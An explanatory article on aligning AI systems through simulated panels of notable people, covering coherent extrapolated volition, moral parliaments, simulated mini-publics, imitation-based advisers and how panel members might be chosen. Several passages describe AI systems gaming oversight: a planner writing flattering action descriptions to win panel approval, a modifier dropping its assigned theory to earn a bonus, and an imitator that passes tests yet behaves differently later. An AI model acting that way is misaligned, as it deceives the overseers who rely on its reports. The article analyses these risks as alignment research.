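# Deriving AI values from simulated panels of notable people

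## The idea of a simulated panel and the problem it answers

A simulated panel is a group of computer models, each built to answer as one particular person would, whose combined judgements guide an AI system. Some writers on AI alignment would fill such a panel with notable people, such as philosophers, judges, scientists and religious teachers. Notability means only that a lot of text about somebody exists, and many notable people were neither wise nor good. The designer builds a simulation of each person, or panellist, from what they wrote and what others wrote about them, asks every simulated panellist for a judgement, and then uses what they agree on to train or restrain the system.

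The idea seems to have no single founding paper. Its parts appear in forum posts, essays, experiments with simulated deliberation and an older literature on extrapolating human wishes. Contributors include the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Chris Leong.

### Why a procedure and not a list

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the alignment problem in two. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is which values to encode, and a simulated panel is an answer to that part. Gabriel doubts that the two separate cleanly. Reinforcement learning, the training method he looks at most closely, has a system maximise a numerical reward. That fits a moral theory about maximising happiness rather well, but it is much less obvious how to fit it to a theory of rights, which rules out some acts even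 if they would increase total happiness.

The simplest normative answer is to write the values down. Researchers do roughly this in Constitutional AI, a training method in which they draft a set of principles for the model to follow. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) objects that principles compiled by one research team don't adequately represent the values of different groups.

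*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a problem with lists of values that a broader team would not solve. Suppose human psychology contains hundreds of drives, U1, U2, U3 and so on, and programmers manage to write rough copies of the first ten. The copies will differ from the originals in places, and the drives from U11 onwards will have no effect on the machine. It might then protect people from harm by restricting their liberty, because liberty was not among the ten. Yudkowsky also complains that people who write such lists never plan for the list being wrong.

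Judging by the historical record, people in earlier eras would probably have chosen the wrong values for an AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that restates Yudkowsky's proposal, imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writes that an advanced AI in the 1960s would have absorbed the racist, sexist and anti-gay views then common. Present norms likely have comparably serious flaws, and a powerful system could lock them in.

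People who disagree about values may also find it easier to agree on a method. Arbital compares them to two physicists, one convinced that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other that it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into a machine, and a compromise at 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither, but both might accept a machine that weighs evidence by agreed rules. Gabriel makes a similar argument from political philosophy. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. He concludes that the task is to find a fair process for choosing principles.

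The designer still has to make a moral choice. Gabriel points out that if a system is to learn good conduct from a moral expert, someone has to decide who the expert is. Yudkowsky concedes that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision. The case for a procedure is therefore that it requires less agreement than a fixed list of values and leaves more room to correct mistakes. A simulated panel leaves that room only if someone can run it again. A designer who consults a panel once and permanently trains the answers into the system has produced another fixed list, though it is longer and its origin is easier to defend.

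### The machinery

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its output depends on the text it is given, so adding a description at the start changes its answers. A persona is a description or body of text that makes the model answer as a particular person or kind of person. For example, a model given a biography of Florence Nightingale and a selection of her letters will answer a question about nursing in her manner. Whether she would have given that answer is a separate question, called fidelity.

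Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model itself, whereas a persona works only while its text is in the model's input. A designer might fine-tune a model on one person's collected writings to make a simulated panellist, or on the panel's answers to shape the system that the public will use.

A reward model takes a prompt p and a candidate response o and returns a score, r(p, o). Developers train it on examples of better and worse responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. One reward model can represent a whole panel, or each person i can have a separate one, rᵢ(p, o), which preserves disagreement that a single score would hide.

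### Five steps

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI system to talk with patients. One patient is dying and does not know it, and the family asks the system not to say so. The designers ask 100 simulated panellists whether the system should tell the patient the truth. Sixty-two say it should, and 38 say it should not.

To get that far, and to do anything with the answer, the designers have to take five steps.

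1. Choose the people. In the invented case someone settled on 100 names, and on a list from which to draw them.
2. Build the simulations, by writing personas, by fine-tuning, or both.
3. Put questions to them. The wording matters: a panellist who hears that the patient has asked for the truth may answer differently from one who hears only of the family's request.
4. Combine the answers. A simple majority makes 62 out of 100 a decision to tell, while a two-thirds rule leaves the matter open.
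5. Install the result, so that the system's behaviour depends on it. The designers could train a reward model to score truthful answers higher in such cases, or have the system consult the panel whenever a case comes up.

An error at any step carries into the next. If most of the 100 people come from one culture, even perfect simulations of them will reproduce that culture's view of families and deathbeds, and a strict rule for combining their answers will not reveal the skew.

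A current line of research follows nearly the same steps with different people. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study a system that answers a contentious question by picking a relevant population, such as the user's country, querying simulated individuals from it, and writing a reply that reflects their range of views. The designers might simulate 1,000 people out of millions and consult ten for any one question. These people are not chosen for being notable, so the work bears on the method and not on the wisdom of particular people.

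Kraiczy and colleagues also aim for proportional representation, whereas a panel of notable people would usually aim for agreement. By their definition, a group that makes up at least ℓ/k of the people simulated has a claim to ℓ of the k places among the consulted answers. With ten places in the hospital case, the 62 have a claim to six and the 38 to three, provided the members of each group value similar answers. Rounding down leaves the tenth place unclaimed. A reply built from those ten answers would set out both views. That may suit a user who wants to think the question over, but the hospital's system still has to either tell the patient or not.

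### Coherent extrapolated volition

The simulated panel descends from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions.

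Yudkowsky's conditions are that people know more, think faster, are closer to the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together. Arbital restates these as three conditions: people would know everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and would understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, means strong agreement among many volitions that are neither self-contradictory nor unpredictable, with no strong disagreement against it. He says this is not a majority vote, so a weak and confused preference in 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one in 10 per cent. Ruling out one narrow kind of future also takes less agreement than steering humanity into one. In the same essay he downgrades these rules to provisional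 ones, having changed his mind within two days of writing them. Where wishes do not cohere, the AI must not force them to. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still differ about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second.

A plain simulated panel differs from this in whose judgement it uses, what state of mind those people are in, and what the answer is for.

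A panel starts from the people its designer picked, rather than from every living human as CEV does. Yudkowsky considered giving more weight to the wise and kind but disliked the idea, because he says programmers who write their own criteria of wisdom into the search are taking over the world by proxy. Others have since argued for a selective CEV.

CEV is based on what people would want after learning and reflection, while a panel is based on what the chosen people would say as they are. If one of the 100 panellists were a nineteenth-century physician who believed that bad news hastens death, the panel would record his answer as "do not tell", even though it rests on a mistake. CEV would be based on what he would want once he knew the truth.

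A designer can add some of this to a panel through idealisation, for example by giving the physician modern evidence, the best opposing arguments and a second chance to answer. This moves the panel towards CEV, but not very far. Yudkowsky had in mind a model of each mind detailed enough to predict its opinion after a year of thought or fifty more years of growing up, and a persona with extra reading is much cruder. Idealisation also reintroduces the designer's judgement, because someone has to choose the evidence and the arguments. Gabriel raises two related problems for any scheme based on informed preferences. It puts a corrective filter over what people actually prefer, and, if Hume was right, full information is compatible with wanting almost anything, including harm to others. A physician who withheld the truth out of deference to families, rather than from a mistake about medicine,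 might read all the evidence and give the same answer.

The last difference is that CEV was meant as a starting point. Its first output could be a decision to replace CEV with something else or to shut the AI down. The five steps include no provision for such a decision. If panellists are to have a say over the panel's own rules, the designer must ask them about those rules and be ready to act on their answers.

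### Surveys and moral parliaments

Designers can also ask living people directly. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a language model interview participants about their values in particular situations, and then reconciled the results into a target for training. The participants answered for themselves, so they could correct a misreading or refuse to take part, which the people imitated in a simulated panel cannot do. The interview process often ranked "expert" values highest without anyone defining an expert beforehand; on abortion, for instance, these included the values of women who had themselves sought advice about it. Designers of a simulated panel of notable people choose whose values count before asking anything, but the panel can include the dead and answer new questions at any time.

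The moral parliament is easier to confuse with a simulated panel, because it too has members who debate and vote. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed it as a way for one person to decide how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain, and the person does what the parliament decides. In his example, someone assigns 90 per cent to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates concede most matters in return for getting their way on the few they care about most, so the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks.

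Newberry and Ord (2021) formalised the proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They favour choosing the winner by lottery, with each option's probability equal to its share of the votes, which stops a majority from winning every decision. In Bostrom's version, the delegates believe the winner is chosen this way, but the option with the most votes always wins.

Hendrycks mixes two kinds of delegate, people and moral theories. He describes an automated moral parliament that steers an AI by simulating stakeholders with different values, but a few paragraphs later he allocates its seats to theories, with 40 per cent utilitarian, 30 per cent Kantian and 30 per cent virtue ethics. The same count means different things in the two cases. If the delegates represent theories, 62 out of 100 in favour of telling the patient means that one decision-maker puts 62 per cent of their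 confidence in theories that favour telling. On a panel, the 62 votes come from people, or models of them, who may each hold several theories or none, and the count alone doesn't measure how likely they are to be right.

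## Four ways to connect a panel to an AI system

People have proposed four main ways to carry out the last of the five steps, installing the panel's answers. The panel can approve or veto a system's actions, supply its training data, advise the humans who make decisions, or write the principles that the system follows. Most of the proposals involve simulating ordinary citizens, social groups or moral theories, and none includes a list of notable people.

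### A check on actions

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, its imitations of human writing changed some people's minds about AI risk. One forum user argued that a model able to imitate how people write could probably imitate their common sense and moral judgement too. An AI system could then describe each action it was considering to a simulated person, or to an ensemble of them, and ask whether they approved. In the user's example, the system asks a simulated Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain from *Star Trek*, whether he approves of turning everything into paperclips. He would not, so the system would drop the plan. The example refers to a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys everything people value in the process.

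The user expected such a check only to stop disastrous actions, not to find the best one. People wouldn't have to agree on a formal theory of ethics first.

Another user replied that this solved the wrong problem. Alignment researchers mostly expect a powerful AI to understand what people want, but they worry that nobody knows how to make it act on that understanding.

This objection is strongest against a system that consults its panel and then decides for itself what to do with the answer. Designers could instead put the check in separate software that carries out only the actions the panel approves, which would make the planning system's own goals matter less. But the panellists judge a description of the action, and if the planner writes it, training that rewards completed plans will favour flattering descriptions. In the hospital case, "comfort the patient and respect the family's wishes"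 would probably get more votes than "hide the diagnosis from a dying patient", though both could describe the same message. The designers would need descriptions from a source that isn't rewarded when the panel approves. They would also have to decide what counts as an action, since putting every sentence of a conversation to 100 panellists would be slow and expensive.

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) worked out a related system in much more detail. Its delegates are moral theories, as in the moral parliament, and the version they tested had three: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. They hoped such a parliament could restrain a misbehaving AI faster than human reviewers could.

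Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. Suppose 20 people are stranded on an island with little food. In an example that Ouwerx and colleagues give, the deontologist's generator proposes equal shares. The utilitarian modifier changes this to shares in proportion to the calories each person says they need. The virtue ethicist's modifier then adds that the survivors must not lie about their needs. The other two opening answers go through the same treatment, which leaves three finished answers, A₁, A₂ and A₃. The parliament scores each of them as

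S(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(Aᵢ)

where sⱼ is the score from theory j's evaluator and wⱼ is the designer's confidence in that theory. The answer with the highest total wins. A modifier earns a bonus in training when its version comes out on top, but only if its own delegate's evaluator scores that version above a threshold. Without the threshold, a modifier could collect the bonus by abandoning its theory and pleasing everyone else.

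Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave three chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 moral questions with answers that people had scored under each theory, and then asked them to score 20 more. The squared errors, summed over all 60 scores, were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, a typical error of about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. The same chatbots had errors of 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6 in the baseline condition, but the comparison was unfair because there they got no examples and had to give one score for all three theories. For example, people had rated "it is acceptable to lie to prevent harm" at 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics, and no single number is close to all three. The experiment shows that a chatbot can roughly imitate a person's scoring after 40 examples. It didn't test whether the rewriting produces good compromises or whether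 the parliament could restrain anything.

The mechanism would work the same way with people as delegates, and Ouwerx and colleagues suggest members of a president's cabinet. With 100 panellists, though, it would get unwieldy, because each of the 100 opening answers would go through 99 rewrites. They also note Newberry and Ord's finding that moral parliaments in general can make intransitive choices, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A check that considers actions one pair at a time could therefore approve a series of changes that leads back to where it started. Putting many decisions to the parliament together reduces the problem but makes the debate harder to manage.

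### A source of training data

A check does not change the underlying system. *What to do with imitation humans*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, asks whether developers could instead use queries to imitation humans to train a separate, non-human AI. That AI would learn from the panel's answers and could then run without the panel.

*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023), a post cited here in its Korean translation, *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, sets out the most detailed plan of this sort. Leike distinguishes aligning an AI with the person using it from aligning it with a group, which has to decide what the AI may do and how it behaves by default. For example, the group would decide whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke. Leike, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that technology companies were making most such decisions on their own.

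His alternative borrows the idea of a mini-public from deliberative democracy. A mini-public is a small, randomly chosen group of citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. The same steps would apply to a panel of notable people, though his proposal uses citizens.

Developers collect questions about values, such as chatbot conversations on politically sensitive subjects. They then pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record everything. An AI assistant does the research and writes neutral summaries so participants can concentrate on the value judgements. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views. The developers fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant's side of the discussion, given that participant's background pages. To answer a new question, they run several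 copies of the model with different background pages, let the copies deliberate, and combine the results.

Leike imagines a button next to each ChatGPT response that lets a user object to it. Pressing it starts a simulated mini-public, which considers whether the response was appropriate. The user can read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagrees with ChatGPT, the case can go to human reviewers, who decide what ChatGPT learns from it in training. Leike wants this for the huge number of small questions that no real mini-public could get through, not as a replacement for real mini-publics on important ones.

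The method of combining answers greatly affects the result, and he considers three. The participants could debate until they compromise. They could hold an ordinary vote, which tends to override minorities with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, where casting n votes on a question uses n² credits from a fixed budget. If each of the 38 panellists in the hospital case who opposed telling the patient cared enough to spend four credits on two votes, and each of the 62 in favour spent one credit on one vote, the 38 would win by 76 votes to 62. Quadratic voting is hard to run with real people because they have an incentive to trade votes secretly, but developers can prevent simulated voters from doing so.

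Leike would also repeat the deliberation with different simulated participants to see how much the outcome depends on who takes part. This seems wise because replacing two of the six simulated panellists in *Simulating Ethics* (2025) changed the other four's final positions, even though both panels reached the same conclusion.

He acknowledges several drawbacks. Nobody can be held responsible for a bad decision, although anyone can read the discussion that led to it. Language models reproduce stereotypes from their training data, and in 2023 it was technically hard to make a simulated participant learn about an unfamiliar subject and change its mind as a person would. A democratic process can also produce a silly result, as when "Boaty McBoatface" won a public poll to name a British research ship.

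Leike regards the plan as a concrete step towards CEV, but it omits most of the extrapolation. The model imitates people as they were when the developers recorded them. If people's moral views improve, the developers have to record new deliberations before the system can reflect the change.

Recordings of deliberations would be hard to get for notable people. Developers can't ask Florence Nightingale to deliberate with 99 others. They would have to train on her letters and books, which contain many of her conclusions but fewer examples of her responding to a new argument. Leike also wants developers to keep checking simulated results against real deliberations, and notes that this works only if the background pages belong to real people who can take part. Dead panelists couldn't take part, and famous living ones could do so only if they were willing to give up the time.

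### A set of advisers

Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, comes closer to a panel of notable people. He would have an AI lab choose people it considers wise, such as philosophers, scientists and policy advisers, and train a separate model to imitate each one. The models would then discuss a problem and advise the decision-maker. The training plan, which he describes as a rough draft, starts with a model trained on internet text and fine-tunes it on progressively better material, first clean text, then published philosophy and serious discussions, then everything available from the people on the list. The model is split into one per person only at the end. Each of these could be a fully fine-tuned model or a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model.

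Leong keeps the advisers separate because he thinks a mixture of wise advice may not itself be wise. Warren Buffett might give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development, but someone who followed half of each man's advice might do worse than someone who committed to either. (Leong doesn't propose either man as a panellist.) A single model trained on feedback from many raters would probably blend their views inconsistently, though he accepts that sceptics could call even the wisest individuals inconsistent.

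Leong's main safety argument is that training a model to imitate a person is safer than rewarding it for advice that human raters find wise. A model rewarded for such advice may learn to persuade the raters of things that are false. A model trained to imitate a person X can also deceive its developers, but the deception would be about whether X would say Y, which Leong thinks is less likely to do harm than deception about whether Y is true. It is also easier to catch, because the developers can ask X if she is alive or, if she is dead, keep some of her writing out of the training data and see whether the model predicts it. Finding out that a piece of advice was unwise might take years and a damaging failure.

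*What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, a forum post about imitating researchers to speed up their work, makes a similar argument for imitation. Copying humans is a simple training objective, and a successful copy should be about as well aligned as the humans it copies. But the post explicitly assumes that developers have solved inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the objective its training rewarded. Leong doesn't assume this, and says inner alignment might still be a problem for imitators. A model could give Nightingale's answers on every test and behave differently later. He suggests averaging the weights of several models as a possible remedy, but calls the idea speculative.

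Even an honest imitation of X shows only what X would say. An accurate simulation of the nineteenth-century physician will advise against telling the patient, and the people running the hospital still have to work out that his medicine was wrong. Leong's argument therefore gives good reason to think imitation is a safer way to build advisers, but no reason to obey them. The argument is also weaker if developers use the advisers to train another AI. Leong suggests that the advisers could produce training data for a wise AI, but that AI would then be rewarded for satisfying them and might do so by misleading them.

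Several of his other doubts concern the people on the list. The wisest might refuse permission to use their data, and the dead can't provide more. He suspects that only living people who cooperate could supply enough data for an accurate model. Paying them might encourage them to give the answers the lab wants, and an imitation of someone hostile to the lab might work against the lab. He calls his assessments "essentially hot-takes", and the essay reports no experiments. He defends choosing people subjectively, partly because the choice is at least open.

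*Council of High Intelligence* (0xNyk, 2026) is software that sets up an advisory panel of 18 personas, among them Aristotle, the physicist Richard Feynman, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the programmer Linus Torvalds. The personas run on language models from several companies and discuss a user's difficult decision over several rounds. 0xNyk argues that a single model gives one confident line of reasoning, which may be wrong, whereas a council produces disagreement that the user can examine. The software is designed to help a person make a decision, not to align an AI system. It seems to be the nearest thing to a working panel of notable people, and it shows that assembling the personas is now the easy part of building one.

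### An author of principles

A panel could write the constitution for Constitutional AI. In 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for steering AI democratically, and one response was a kind of tournament in which every voter submits a constitution. A GPT model takes two of them, simulates a debate between their supporters, and merges them into one that both sides would accept. It repeats this until one constitution remains, which would take 99 merges for a panel of 100.

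The proposer tested it with social groups in place of individual voters. The model wrote constitutions for millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. It merged the millennials' constitution with the women's and the conservatives' with the liberals', then merged the two results. The environmentalists' constitution was left out of the mergers. In the debates, each side politely praised the other's priorities and asked for its own to be included as well. The proposer admitted that the model did little more than pool the ideas.

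In fact, some ideas were lost in the merging. The conservative constitution included limited government, personal responsibility and the rule of law. The first two were dropped when it was merged with the liberal one, and the third was dropped in the next merge. The final text calls for a balance between traditional values and progressive change but doesn't specify that balance. Few people would object to it, but it wouldn't help the hospital. All 100 panellists could support a principle such as "respect both the patient's autonomy and the family's wishes" and still split 62 to 38 on what to do.

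One commenter complained that the method relied too heavily on what the model had absorbed from the internet about different groups' opinions, and wanted more input from users at each stage. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) instead collected public preferences through Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a constitution, and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. A conservative participant could have argued for limited government directly, without relying on a model to produce the argument.

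Merging by debate also favours the best debaters. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), pairs of language-model personas debated everyday moral dilemmas, mostly about relationships. Liberal and open-minded personas persuaded their opponents more often and reached consensus more efficiently. If simulated notable people behave the same way, a constitution drafted by debate would lean towards the panellists with persuasive personas, even if each panellist starts with an equal vote.

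Developers might do better by training a model to negotiate properly. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning to Negotiate*. They fixed the goal in advance instead of having the personas write principles. The goal, which they called Collective Agency, is to expand the ability of individuals and groups to act, through knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Their personas represent opposed priorities, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, rather than particular people. They used another model to generate 25 pairs of opposed personas and 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from who gets the last ventilator to what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.

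Two copies of Qwen3-14B take opposite personas and negotiate over each dilemma for up to seven turns. Only one copy learns. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the two have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, the learning copy writes up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they haven't, the score is zero.

The model goes through each dilemma eight times, and the training compares the eight attempts with one another. Attempt i, with score rᵢ, gets the advantage

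Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The training makes the dialogue more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose seven attempts score 4 and one ends in deadlock. The mean is 3.5, so the deadlock falls seven times as far below the mean as each success rises above it. The training therefore pushes hard against failing to agree.

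Agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent during training, and the average negotiation shortened from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues then compared the negotiating model with the original Qwen model and with a version trained towards Collective Agency without negotiation. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, picked the better answer in each pair. The figures below are for answers generated with some randomness.

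| Comparison | Wins on resolving conflict | Wins on Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating model against original | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Negotiating model against non-negotiating version | 72.8% | 40.4% |
| Non-negotiating version against original | 41.8% | 68.7% |

Training the model towards a goal without negotiation made it worse at handling conflict than it was before training. Adding negotiation reversed this decline but weakened the model's performance on the goal itself when the question involved no conflict. Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't separate the effect of negotiation from the effects of the dilemmas, the opposed personas or the training method, so they can't say how much of the gain came from negotiating. All the judges were language models.

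They also acknowledge that quick agreement may just mean premature compromise, and one of their examples looks like that. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona favors protecting confidentiality and the other favors justice for the prisoner. In the negotiating model's solution, the therapist encourages the client to confess voluntarily, which ensures the prisoner's exoneration. GPT-5.2 rated this above the original model's answer. But the dilemma is hard because the client might refuse, and the part of the solution that Anantaprayoon and colleagues print has no plan for that.

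### When the panel is wrong, silent or split

Suppose the hospital's panel contains too many nineteenth-century physicians and wrongly decides against telling patients that they are dying. If the panel is a check, it will block truthful messages until someone notices and replaces it, but the underlying system will be unaffected. Wrongly approving an action could be much worse, because some actions are irreversible. If the panel's answers were used in training, the mistake is harder to find and remove, and the system might extend it to cases the panel never considered, such as hiding the side effects of a drug. If the panel only advises, it does less damage as long as a doctor can overrule it. Leong expects people to treat a group of simulated advisers with caution because they disagree so much, but that caution won't help if they all agree on the wrong answer. With a written constitution,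 anyone can read the sentence about deferring to families and delete it, at least before training begins.

Whichever design the hospital uses, a simulated panellist doesn't learn what happened to the patients. A living physician who advised silence might change his mind after meeting a widow who never got to say goodbye, but his simulation will give the same advice next year unless somebody adds her story to its persona.

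A person's lack of a view is harder to detect than an error, because a language model will usually answer anyway. For example, a model with Nightingale's persona will give an opinion on chatbots, though she left none. Designers therefore have to give panellists a way to abstain and decide how to treat abstentions. If the panel serves as a check, they must choose between allowing whatever it doesn't veto and forbidding whatever it doesn't approve. In training data, an abstention leaves a gap, which the system fills by generalising from other cases. Leong would look for questions where an imitation is especially unsure and put them to the real person or, if that person is dead, to an expert on their work. A constitution will never cover every case, so the system has to interpret the text by itself in the cases it leaves out.

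The 62–38 split causes the most trouble when the panel serves as a check. If an action needs approval from two-thirds of the panel, telling the patient fails with 62 votes, and telling a comforting lie fails with 38 at most. The system therefore says nothing about the diagnosis, which is what the family asked for, so the smaller group gets its way. Training data can record a split if the developers keep the proportions. If they keep only the majority answer, the trained system will treat a 62–38 question like a unanimous one. Disagreement is easiest to handle when the panel serves as an adviser, because a doctor can hear both sides and then decide, but this works only where a human has time to decide.

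When the panel writes principles, panellists who disagree tend to settle on vague wording. Training on negotiation encourages this, because a deadlock earns no reward, however good the reasons for it. CEV, by contrast, rules out forcing agreement. To follow that rule, a designer would have to reward simulated panellists for reporting real disagreements, then let someone outside the panel decide.

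## Who should be on the panel

The designers of the hospital's system still need 100 names. They could choose the most famous people, or people with expertise in medicine, law or ethics. They could ask people they trust for recommendations, or look for moral exemplars, people admired for how they lived. They could also choose names by lottery.

A lottery needs a sampling frame, the list from which the designers draw names. If they draw from the whole population, the panel will consist of ordinary citizens, like Leike's mini-publics. Drawing from an encyclopedia will produce a panel of notable people, limited to those who met the encyclopedia's criteria for inclusion.

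Three awkward candidates show how the methods differ. One is Adolf Hitler. Another is William Shockley, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor and later proposed paying people with low IQs to be sterilised. The third is a hypothetical village midwife who wisely settled her neighbours' quarrels for 40 years and never wrote anything down.

| Method | Hitler | Shockley | The midwife |
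|---|---|---|---|
| Fame | In, near the top | Probably in | Out |
| Expertise | Out, unless political success counts | In, if science counts | Out, unless someone tests skill and not publications |
| Recommendation | Out, unless the recommenders admire him | Depends on whether they know his views | In, if one of them knew her |
| Moral example | Out | Out | In, if someone recorded her life |
| Lottery of everyone alive, held in the candidate's lifetime | Same tiny chance as anyone | Same tiny chance as anyone | Same tiny chance as anyone |

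Only the search for moral exemplars reliably keeps both men out, and it does so because whoever runs the search has already judged them. Every method except the lottery puts the midwife at a disadvantage.

### What fame selects

Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015), in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, started with 997,276 people who had Wikipedia pages and kept the 11,341 who had articles in more than 25 languages. They ranked them by a Historical Popularity Index. For anyone born at least 70 years before 2013, the index is

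HPI = ln L + ln L* + log₄ A + ln v − ln CV

where L is the number of language editions with an article on the person, and L* is an adjusted count that is lower when most of the readers use only a few editions. A is the number of years since the person's birth, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV measures how much the page views fluctuate. Younger people lose some points so that recent celebrities don't crowd out everyone else.

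The formula does not account for whether a person did good or harm. Among people born between 1850 and 1899, Hitler ranks first with 30.58 and Gandhi sixth with 29.14, followed by Stalin, Lenin and Mussolini.

Fame tracks achievement in some fields. For 19 Olympic swimmers, the number of gold medals and the swimmer's sex together explained 74 per cent of the variation in how many Wikipedia language editions covered them. Yu and colleagues also compared their data with *Human Accomplishment*, a book by Charles Murray that scores people in the arts and sciences. For the 1,570 people in both, the number of editions explained only 18 per cent of the variation in Murray's scores. Nobody can run the same check for moral judgement, because it has no measure of achievement comparable to a medal count.

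*A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) provides a much larger frame. It covers 2.29 million people, or about one in 43,000 of everyone who has ever lived. To be included, a person needs an entry in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and a biography in the English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese or Swedish Wikipedia.

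If the hospital's designers drew 100 names at random from this database, they would get on average about 31 people from the arts and media, 28 from sport, 27 leaders, and 12 academics, scientists and explorers. The leaders would include 14 politicians but only three religious figures and three people from law or diplomacy. The remaining two of the 100 would come from a leftover category that includes relatives of famous people and criminals known only for their crimes.

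The mix also depends on the period. Religious and military figures are prominent until the early fifteenth century, while sport becomes the largest category after 1950. About half the people in the database are still alive. Laouenan and colleagues estimate that the historical record loses 15.2 per cent of its notable people each century, or about 81 per cent after a thousand years. The estimate assumes that every age had the same proportion of people worth recording. If they are right, a lottery among notable people is much less likely to pick somebody from the eleventh century than somebody equally accomplished today.

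The seven languages are all European, so the inclusion rule left out about 570,000 people who have Wikipedia biographies but none in English or another Western language. About 343,000 of them appear in what Laouenan and colleagues call Eastern editions, such as the Japanese one. *A Brief History of Human Time* analyses an earlier version of the database, in which Asia and the Southern Hemisphere together accounted for 20 per cent in 2000, although most of the world's people live there. *Human Biographical Record (HBR)*, by Nekoei and Sinn, describes a larger dataset of more than seven million people, built from Wikidata and all 292 language editions of Wikipedia. Using it should reduce the bias towards European languages, but many of the extra people probably have very short records.

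According to Laouenan and colleagues, women made up 5 to 10 per cent of the notable people alive around 1750 and 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the continent, at the end of the study period. The *Age dataset* (2022) covers 1.22 million notable people who have died, of whom about 107,000 (9 per cent) are women.

Limiting the panel to more famous people doesn't raise the share of women. Mic's *This List of the 100 Most Famous People in History* counted eight women in Pantheon's top 100 and 37 in its top 500. *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia* (2014) used PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it, to rank historical figures in each of 24 Wikipedia language editions. The top 100 lists had an average of 5.2 women each. Switching to another encyclopedia may not help either. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) cites informal studies that found Wikipedia's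 share of women similar to that of other reference works.

Designers can correct these proportions with quotas, for example by drawing 50 women and 50 men, but notability still doesn't measure wisdom. On Laouenan and colleagues' index, the ten most famous women who died between 1980 and 2019 include Mother Teresa and Margaret Thatcher, but most of the others were film stars and singers. Some of them may have had excellent moral judgement, but they are on the list because they were famous.

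### Recommendations and moral exemplars

An alignment researcher explained on a forum how he would look for five people to govern an advanced AI. He meant real people, but the designers of a simulated panel could search in the same way. He would ask people he already trusts how they would search, and look for candidates whom several of them named independently. He would also get to know people who are widely considered trustworthy and find out what that reputation was based on.

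He would prefer older people who had been through intense pressure without changing deeply. They should be able to cooperate and to change their minds when they hear a good argument, and they should have little to gain personally. He would want as much diversity as possible without lowering the standard, because agreement among very different people is less likely to be groupthink.

Another user objected that finding wise people has the same problems as building a wise AI. Nobody knows exactly what wisdom is, people may behave differently in power than they did when tested, and some candidates will pretend to be wise. The researcher answered that he had no special trick. He thought he would have a good chance of success with a year, plenty of money and nobody putting pressure on him, but he couldn't do it reliably if people were trying to deceive him. He also didn't trust governments to make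 the choice.

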